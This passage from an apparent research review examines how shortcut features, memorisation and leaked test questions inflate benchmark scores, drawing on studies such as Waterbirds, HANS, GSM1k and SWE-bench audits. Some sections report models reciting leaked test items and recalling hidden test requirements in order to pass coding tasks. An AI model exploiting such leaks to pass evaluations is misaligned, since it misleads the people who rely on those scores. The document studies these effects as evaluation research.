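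The team then trained an image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. When the team made the birds larger or removed the background's colour, the network classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately.

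Availability and predictivity are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as the shortcut becomes more correlated with the label.

The result on layers supports premise 3, that larger models use shortcuts more, but it comes from small networks trained from scratch on 3,200 examples. Pretraining could change this result by making the features of the true rule easier to extract.

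### Memorising the exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case that capacity hurts. It studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to get every training example right. The two tasks were Waterbirds and telling blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Gender is a shortcut in CelebA because few of the blond people are men.

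Such exceptions are rare. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and in CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave rare groups extra weight in training, so that each combination of label and shortcut counted equally. They measured worst-group error, the error rate for the combination a model handles worst.

On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new photos. The widest networks got every training photo right, but their worst-group error on new photos was above 60%, worse than guessing between two labels. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best overparameterised model had 42.4%. Average test error fell as the models grew, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown an improvement.

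One of their simulations helps explain the result. Of 3,000 training examples, 2,700 agree with the shortcut and 300 contradict it. The shortcut's signal is almost free of noise, but the signal for the true label is noisy. At the noise levels they chose, the best rule based on the true signal gets roughly 476 examples wrong, or about 16%.

A small model cannot memorise many examples. Errors on the 300 exceptions count heavily in training because those examples are given extra weight, so the model does best by using the true signal. A large model can reach zero training error by following the shortcut and memorising the 300 exceptions, or by following the true signal and memorising the 476 examples on which noise makes that signal misleading. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the solution that requires less memorising, which here is the shortcut. Memorising one exception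 doesn't help with the next, so the model fails on new items where the shortcut and the true signal conflict. In this simulation, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones.

The count also shows that the share of training examples that agree with the shortcut matters. If the shortcut were right on only half of the examples, a model that followed it would have to memorise 1,500 exceptions. In the simulation with equal groups, large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. The relative informativeness of the two signals matters too, since extra size did harm only when the shortcut's signal was at least as informative as the true signal.

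Sagawa and colleagues reversed the effect on real images by discarding data until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. Larger networks then did better than smaller ones. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary training, which gives rare groups no extra weight. Without that weight, models of every size did badly, with a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The extra weight stops helping in large models because it multiplies each example's error, and a model that fits every training example has almost no error left to multiply.

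Developers of language models usually don't know which training examples are exceptions to a shortcut, so the runs that gave those examples no extra weight are closer to their situation. In those runs, average error fell as the models grew, while worst-group error stayed high. The gap between items that agree with the shortcut and items that conflict with it therefore probably widened a little, mainly because the models improved on the items that agree.

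### Learning from the exceptions

Pretrained language models can generalise from a few exceptions rather than just memorise them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then tested them on HANS, where half of the items contradict the word-overlap rule. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora, then tested them on PAWS, which has pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives accuracy in percent.

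| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

A model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50% on HANS, because the rule gives the right answer on half the items. Even if BERT-base and RoBERTa-large got all of those items right, they must also have got at least 25% and 54% of the other half right, respectively. Pretraining on ten times as much text raised the base model's HANS score by 11.6 points, while going from base to large raised it by 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa.

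Tu and colleagues trace the improvement to a few hundred training examples. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, they found 727 in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the first sentence but the label isn't "entailment". (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, so the two teams evidently used different criteria.) To test their explanation, Tu's team removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, about as badly as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had little effect.

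The models also improved most where they had more exceptions to learn from. About 85% of the 727 exceptions contradict the general overlap rule, and few contradict the two narrower rules in HANS. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the items that test the general rule but 63.9% on those that test the subsequence rule.

BERT-base took longer to learn from exceptions than to learn the benchmark. Its MultiNLI score stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the benchmark score levels off may therefore have a model that relies on the shortcut more than it would after further training.

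On PAWS, neither size nor pretraining helped much. The Quora data contains 247 relevant exceptions, but the rule they illustrate is harder to learn than the one in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, all of them quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, the models had difficulty reaching about 90% even with nearly 12,000 examples.

### Does pretraining explain the disagreement?

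Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, returned to Waterbirds and CelebA and added MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network and gave rare groups no extra weight. Larger size did not clearly hurt the worst group in any case. Among pretrained networks, size helped on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the deepest pretrained ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than the shallowest. Networks trained from random parameters neither improved nor got worse with size.

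This contradicts the earlier study less than it appears to. Both studies found poor results at every size in the setting they share, ordinary training without pretraining of the whole network. They differ because Sagawa and colleagues compared large models with small ones that benefited from extra weights, and because Pham and colleagues enlarged pretrained networks. In the earlier Waterbirds experiment, all the models used features from the same fixed pretrained network. Sagawa and colleagues enlarged only the classifier on top, so the larger models could memorise more but had learned nothing more from pretraining.

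Whether size helps can depend on the amount of pretraining data. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compares image models of three sizes, pretrained on either 12.8 million or 1.3 million images and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The table gives their test accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Average, 12.8 million images | Worst group, 12.8 million | Average, 1.3 million images | Worst group, 1.3 million |
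|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million | 89.5 | 71.7 | 83.4 | 41.8 |
| 21.8 million | 96.3 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 46.7 |
| 86.1 million | 96.8 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 44.6 |

After pretraining on more images, bigger models did better on the worst group, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 17.8 points to 7.5. After pretraining on fewer images, the gap was about 41 points for both the smallest and the largest model. Between the two larger models, average accuracy rose by 1.4 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 2.1. This fits the worry about benchmarks, although the fall is small. The two series also differed in how the developers altered images during pretraining, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference.

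Even with pretraining, the benefit of size can depend on how developers handle rare labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the labels were suitably balanced. On CelebA, showing the network the rarer blond photos more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training. The researchers think the network overfitted to the few blond men because it saw them so often. Discarding non-blond photos worked better. On Waterbirds, however, discarding landbird photos did harm because it removed some of the scarce images of landbirds on water.

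### Shortcut saturation

A stronger shortcut in the training data can help a model find the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. This gives the wrong answer for the list 3, 8, 14, 6, 2, because the largest number, 14, is even but the sum, 33, is odd.

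Chou and Hoang varied the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the shortcut was right. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, and at 90% it is a strong but imperfect guide. A transformer processes its input in layers, each with one or more attention heads, which control how much each part of the input contributes. Chou and Hoang trained every combination 30 times from different random starting points. They counted a run as successful if it got all 2,048 conflicting test items right at any check during training. The table gives the share of successful runs.

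| Model | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Strengthening the shortcut left the smallest model stuck on it but helped the two-layer models. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it makes little error on the examples where the shortcut works, so those examples barely change its parameters. The examples where the shortcut fails still produce large errors, so most of the remaining learning comes from them.

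A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. With the usual measure of error, the push that an example gives to a model's output is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose a model knows only the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time. The model minimises its error by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. Each agreeing example then pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each exception with 0.9, which is nine times as much. In general the ratio is

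r / (1 − r),

where r is the share of examples that agree with the shortcut.

But there are also nine agreeing examples for every exception, so the total pushes cancel (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9), and a model that can use only the shortcut stays where it is. The smallest model behaved this way, with a measured ratio of 8.8 when r was 0.9 (predicted 9) and 2.4 when r was 0.7 (predicted 2.3). Strong pushes from the exceptions therefore can't be enough to stop a model from relying on the shortcut.

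The model also needs to get the exceptions right without getting the agreeing examples wrong. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer makes this possible, because one layer can keep the shortcut while the other learns the true rule. In the model with two layers and two heads, the average ratio at r = 0.9 was 16.8, though it varied widely between runs. Successful runs ended with 22% of attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in failed runs. These are correlations, since the experimenters did not change the attention to test whether that would lead to success.

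The shortcut may also have helped because using it requires a model to learn whether a number is odd or even, which is a step in working out whether the sum is odd or even. At r = 0.9, the two-layer, two-head model had formed a strong internal distinction between odd and even numbers by the time its reliance on the largest number peaked, whereas at r = 0.5 that distinction stayed weak. If this is why the shortcut helped, the result would not carry over to shortcuts that share nothing with the skill, such as recognising a hospital's metal token instead of signs of pneumonia.

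The advantage of the larger models is also less general than the main result suggests. In one variant, the task was to find the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number. Here the smallest models did better. One-layer, one-head models succeeded in up to 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this. In an easier version of the original task, with numbers only up to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in every run even when the shortcut was uninformative.

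Many successes were also temporary. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head model succeeded at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later returned to the shortcut. With the same penalty, the one-layer, one-head model failed at every value of r, so its drop from 33% to 0% depends on the training settings. All the models were tiny, and the effect of going from one layer to two is weak evidence of what happens between 8 billion parameters and 70 billion.

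Saturation and memorisation are compatible because they concern the exceptions at different stages. Exceptions can drive learning only while the model gets them wrong. The large networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments had memorised every exception, so these examples had no more influence than any others.

### When each effect is likely

When the training data contains no counterexamples to a shortcut, extra capacity does not in itself lead a model to abandon it. The shortcut and the true rule fit the data equally well, and simplicity bias usually favours the shortcut. Most of the planted-trigger prompts contained no example that contradicted the trigger. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Tülu3 models of all three sizes also learned to leave out the usual friendly opening when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function".

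If there are some counterexamples to the shortcut, the outcome depends on whether the model can more easily memorise them or learn the rule behind them. Pretraining makes the rule easier to learn, which is probably why size helped in most of the experiments with well-pretrained models. Today's language models have far more pretraining than any model in these experiments, which is a reason to expect size to help them too. But models can also learn a shortcut from pretraining, as they did with the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA.

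The model must also be able to learn the true rule. Larger pretrained models could learn word order in HANS from a few hundred exceptions, but not the subtler differences in PAWS. When a rule is too hard to learn, a larger model can raise its score only by using the shortcut better or memorising more. Reliance on the shortcut could therefore rise with size and then fall once the model can learn the rule, much as the distractor account predicts for U-shaped scaling. None of these experiments covers both stages in one series of models.

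To predict whether a larger model will rely on a benchmark's shortcut more or less, a researcher would need to count the exceptions to the shortcut in the training data and measure how many examples a model needs to learn the true rule. Tu and colleagues could do both because MultiNLI and the Quora data are public. The training data for most leading models is secret, so outsiders have to test the finished model instead.

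## What newly written test questions show

Researchers can find out how much of a model's score comes from having seen the test by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing its scores on the old and new questions. The new questions are held-out items, meaning that neither the model nor its developers have seen them, so the model can't have memorised the answers and the developers can't have tuned it to them.

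Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of a benchmark's questions without having seen any of them, and has memorised the answers to a share *m*. If it is as likely to have memorised an easy question as a hard one, then

public score = a + m(1 − a), held-out score = a, and gap = m(1 − a).

A model that has memorised half of a test's answers gains 30 points if it could otherwise answer 40% of the questions, but only 5 points if it could answer 90%. So when a strong model scores almost as well on newly written questions as on the original test, this is weak evidence that it has not seen the original, but it does show that memorisation added little to its score.

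A shortcut that comes from the way people write questions doesn't change the gap between scores on the original and newly written questions, because it raises both scores equally. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, gives an example from fake-news detection. In one collection of Urdu news, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon fine-tuned a multilingual language model on 80% of the articles, and it classified 92.9% of the remaining 20% correctly. In a second collection, real and fake articles both averaged 160 to 170 words. A model trained on the first collection classified 99.7% of these articles as fake. Half of them were real, so its accuracy was 50.1%.

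The 20% were new to the model, but they had the same difference in length as the training articles. Haroon attributes the collapse to length, which fits the fact that the model labeled nearly every long article fake. But the collections also differ in subject matter, with more politics in the first and more cricket and film in the second. When Haroon cut all the articles in the first collection to 50 words and repeated the original test, accuracy fell only to 92.2%, so the model could do well there without the full difference in length. Shortening the articles in the second collection would test this explanation more directly.

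### Memorisation and model size

If a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, recalling their answers becomes a shortcut. Larger models might use it more because they memorise more text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested memorisation in four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. It gave each model the beginnings of passages from its training data and measured the share that the model continued with exactly the right 50 tokens. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised that share by 19 percentage points.

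Better prediction does not explain the increase. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. The GPT-2 models completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. The sample overrepresented passages that occur many times in GPT-Neo's training data, so the trend with size is more informative than the percentages.

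Reciting a passage is harder than picking a remembered answer from a list, so these results don't show how much a leaked benchmark adds to a score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch on data that included some questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and left others out. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, including four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

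Developers usually train larger models on more data. In a second experiment, Bordt and colleagues scaled the training data with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and saw no clear trend with size in the overall gain. The table shows their results for the lowest and highest numbers of copies, where *m* is each gain divided by the share of held-out questions the model got wrong.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy (%) | Gain from 4 copies (points) | *m*, 4 copies | Gain from 144 copies (points) | *m*, 144 copies |
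|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 5.9 | 10% | 54.2 | 94% |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 11.0 | 20% | 50.8 | 92% |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 15.6 | 31% | 46.9 | 92% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 15.6 | 32% | 43.3 | 90% |

With 144 copies, models of every size memorised nearly everything, and the gain shrank with size mainly because the larger models had fewer wrong answers to correct. With four copies, the larger models memorised about three times as much as the smallest, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. Memorisation had nearly stopped increasing with model size by 774 million parameters.

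### Forgetting

Further training on other text can remove the benefit of leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model with 12 copies of each leaked question. The leak raised its accuracy by 18 points at 40 training tokens per parameter, but had no detectable effect at 300. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

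Many recent models train on well over 200 tokens per parameter, so their developers may have unintentionally weakened the effect of early leaks. The number and timing of copies still matter. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than the same number clustered near the beginning or end.

A model can retain information from leaked test questions even after it seems to have forgotten them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of two test sets, one of arithmetic and one of programming, to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. The researchers then gave both groups the same further training, without leaked questions, and the contaminated models moved ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points.

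The effect of model size depended on the kind of further training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the larger models gained more on the leaked arithmetic test than on a related test that had not leaked, which suggests they were better at recovering memorised answers. After reinforcement learning, that difference was smaller in the larger models, because the contaminated models had also improved on the related test. The evidence for this pattern comes from two sizes in each of two model families. The related test consists of edited versions of the leaked questions, so remembering the originals may have helped there too.

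A few leaked copies of a test may not be enough to raise a model's score when it has to write out solutions instead of choosing an option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data that included the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models benefited more at any number of copies. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, and did so more readily in larger models. None of the models could solve such problems without the leak, so the experiment shows how memorisation works in models that lack the skill being tested.

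Studies of existing models can cover larger models, but researchers can't control which test questions leaked into the training data. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues searched the training data of seven models, with up to 65 billion parameters, for text from 13 benchmarks. They estimated the gain from contamination by comparing each model's full score with its score on the questions they found to be clean. Larger models gained more where they still had room to improve. However, questions that appear on the web may also be easier than the others, which would inflate these estimates. Similar text in the training data doesn't always raise scores. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta classed 52% of the questions in one general-knowledge test as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score.

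For leaked questions, premise 3 of the argument about scale (that larger models use shortcuts more) holds when the number of parameters grows but the training data does not. When both grow, the extra data offsets some or all of the larger model's advantage in memorising. Nobody has trained models of today's size with and without a leak to measure how much of the advantage is offset, and doing so would be very expensive.

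### A new set of arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a public benchmark of multi-step school arithmetic problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a private counterpart called GSM1k. The new problems had to be equally hard so that any drop in scores would come from the model's earlier exposure to GSM8K.

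For each new problem, a writer read three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve and wrote another with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained.

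Several checks tested whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, workers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

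Accuracy on the new problems fell by up to 8%. Most Phi and Mistral models, large and small, did worse, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had some of the skill. Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks. The formula for the gap supports this explanation, since the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve 95% of new problems gains at most 5 points from memorising every answer.

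This is evidence against the conclusion that score gains with scale overstate gains in skill, at least for this benchmark. If a weaker model drops from 70% on the public problems to 62% on new ones and a stronger model stays at 95%, the stronger model's lead grows from 25 points to 33, so the public scores understated the gap between them.

Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned GSM8K's test questions a higher probability, a sign that the questions were in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training method may have passed on information about the solutions. Alternatively, they suggest, developers can fit a benchmark by collecting similar training data and keeping whichever version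 of a model scores best. Many of the little-known models they tested from near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems. That result fits premise 4, that developers train or select models for a high score, better than it fits an effect of size.

### When scores fall but rankings hold

A drop on new questions does not always mean that models have overfitted to the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard benchmark for recognising objects in photos, by following the original procedure. Researchers had been comparing models on the old test set for years. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new one, but the models that did best on the old set still did best.

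Each extra point on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new test, so higher-scoring models lost less. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, those models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning to the old test did not cause the drop. Progress on ImageNet therefore carried over to new photos collected in the same way. But because the new photos had the same kinds of background, the test could not show whether models were using backgrounds to recognise objects.

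The regular relation between the two scores is useful for comparing models, because a model with a higher old score will usually have a higher new score. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's score on the new test and the score the trend predicts from its old one. Suppose the trend predicts 68% on the new test for models that scored 80% on the old one. A model that drops from 80% to 72% has an effective robustness of +4 points, because it dropped 8 points where the trend predicts a drop of 12. A model that drops from 80% to 65% has an effective robustness of −3 points.

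Effective robustness can separate overall skill at the task from reliance on peculiarities of the old test, which a raw score on new questions combines. If a larger model does better on the new test only because it is better at the task overall, its effective robustness is near zero. If larger models relied more on peculiarities of the old test, they would tend to fall below the trend, and their effective robustness would be negative. But if all the models used to draw the trend share a weakness, a model with the same weakness also scores zero.

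Language models show a similar stability in rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models ranked on four benchmarks and on newly generated questions of the same kind. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.972, and it was 0.997 when they compared the original questions with reworded ones. To check that reworded questions could expose a leak, they included a model that researchers had deliberately trained on arithmetic test questions, and it fell 17 places on the reworded versions.

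A leak can exaggerate a large model's lead without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking does not rule this out. Xiao and Cheng also compared the size of the effect across models, which is more relevant here, and found little difference in most cases. The largest difference, 16 points, was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not describe newer ones.

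### Leaks in recent models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models (pretrained only) on 20 benchmarks. The experimenters let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test set this way, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from the original.

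The experimenters then marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last of the four models, while two of the others lost less than 2 points. This comparison shows the leak, but the new score is a poor estimate of skill because a model gets no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway.

On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions remained eligible for credit, so the model answered about 86% of those correctly. It was right on about 92% of the questions it had recited. It may have memorised some of the others without reciting them, so 86% could also be too high. A new set of problems like GSM1k would measure the model's skill much better than either method of scoring.

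Agents can also recall what a hidden test checks. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents carry out by typing commands, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the experimenters asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions didn't mention them. When solving tasks normally, it stated hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in 1 of 63. An automatic judge made these counts. The two models are also different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

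### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The benchmark became a standard measure of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024, but OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

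One reason was faulty tests. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Correct solutions could fail because some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not request.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score had reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, information about which answers the faulty tests accept can raise a model's score more than better programming can. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which a measure stops tracking skill at the top of its range.

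The models had some of that knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced this option. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or descriptions word for word.

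OpenAI does not report how many points the leaks added, so its audit can't show what share of earlier progress was genuine. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that can make rival models look better. That is a reason to look for independent checks, but anyone can see the tests' faults in the public code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of existing software. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed some broken ones, either by luck, by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements,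 or because some tests were too weak to reject an incomplete solution. Much of the 57-point rise must still have come from sound tasks, because the broken ones could account for at most about 30 points.

### Unpublished physics problems

New questions are more informative when they are hard enough to separate the best models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in areas of theoretical physics such as particle physics, gravitation and fluid flow. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring field longer. The answers are numbers that a model is very unlikely to guess.

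Each model worked alone, with tools for writing and running programs. The table gives the number of problems each model solved with and without web search.

| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. The graders at first marked several correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors, which the experts found when they checked their work. A model recalling an expert's solution would have repeated the error, so these cases are especially good evidence that the model calculated its answers.

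Some of the problems also tested whether models would take a shortcut. Many experts had changed something in a calculation from a recent paper, so a model could find the paper and copy its method without noticing the change. In one problem, the published calculation was for five dimensions, but the problem was in four. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas, while GPT-6 Astra got the answer right. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem, taking starting values from a paper instead of from the question, but only when it had web access. The strongest model made this kind of mistake less often than the others. Not all the developers have published their models' sizes, so this comparison is about capability rather than scale.

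The small effect of web search suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature, since many of the problems depend on published formulas that the question doesn't supply. This is different from contamination, because a model that has memorised the formulas still has to choose the right ones and carry out the calculation.

Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks completely, because some of the experts used AI tools to work out their own answers. They also ran each model only once. A model that solves 90% of such problems in the long run would get at least 49 out of 50 about 3% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence of a success rate above 90%, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 95% from 99%. The one problem GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

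### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is a particularly strong held-out question because there is no answer for a model to memorise. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics in the past few months. An OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, by proving that solutions to the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. AI also proved a long-standing conjecture about percolation, which concerns grids whose links are open or closed at random. An infinite connected cluster appears when the share of open links rises past a threshold, and the conjecture states that no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold.

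Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. In a proof checker such as Lean, people or models write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. A model can't pass by writing convincingly or guessing a final answer. If the formal statement expresses the original problem correctly, the checker also avoids the faulty answer keys and weak tests that affected the programming benchmarks.

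The models could draw on earlier mathematics, including partial results and methods that had worked on related problems, as human mathematicians can. Recalling this work would not have been enough, because mathematicians who knew it had failed to solve the problems. So these proofs rule out the extreme view that rising benchmark scores reflect only memorised answers and tricks. They do not show how closely a ten-point rise on a particular benchmark corresponds to a rise in skill.

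A list of solved problems also does not show how often a model succeeds. Ten proofs might come from twelve attempts or from a thousand, and the failures are much less likely to attract attention. This may not matter much in mathematics, where a checker can discard the bad proofs, but most everyday work has no such checker. If a model drafts a contract or summarises a patient's history correctly nine times out of ten, someone still has to find the one it got wrong, and the hardest theorem it has proved is little help in predicting how often it will make such errors.

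Problems with checkable answers also don't test whether an agent can choose what to solve. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting, and that the new problems agents propose often dwell on details of little interest to physicists. They base this on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and acknowledge that they can't quantify it. A benchmark would also have difficulty measuring this, because physicists only partly agree on which problems are interesting.

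## Questions altered so that the shortcut fails

Because newly written questions can contain the same shortcuts as the old ones, researchers also alter questions so that the shortcut no longer gives the right answer. HANS did this for the word-overlap shortcut. Researchers use four main designs to alter questions this way.

| Design | Example | What a drop in accuracy can reveal | What else could cause it |
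|---|---|---|---|
| Change details that should not matter | New names and numbers in an arithmetic problem | Memorised problems | Harder arithmetic, chance |
| Add irrelevant material | A remark that some of the fruit is small | A habit of using every number in the question | Ambiguous wording, longer text |
| Make a small change that calls for a different method | An added condition about the order of three speakers | A habit of applying a familiar method where it does not fit | A harder problem |
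| Select questions that one model got wrong | Photos that GPT-4o misread | Weaknesses nobody had thought to look for | Bad luck, wrong answer keys |

### New names and numbers

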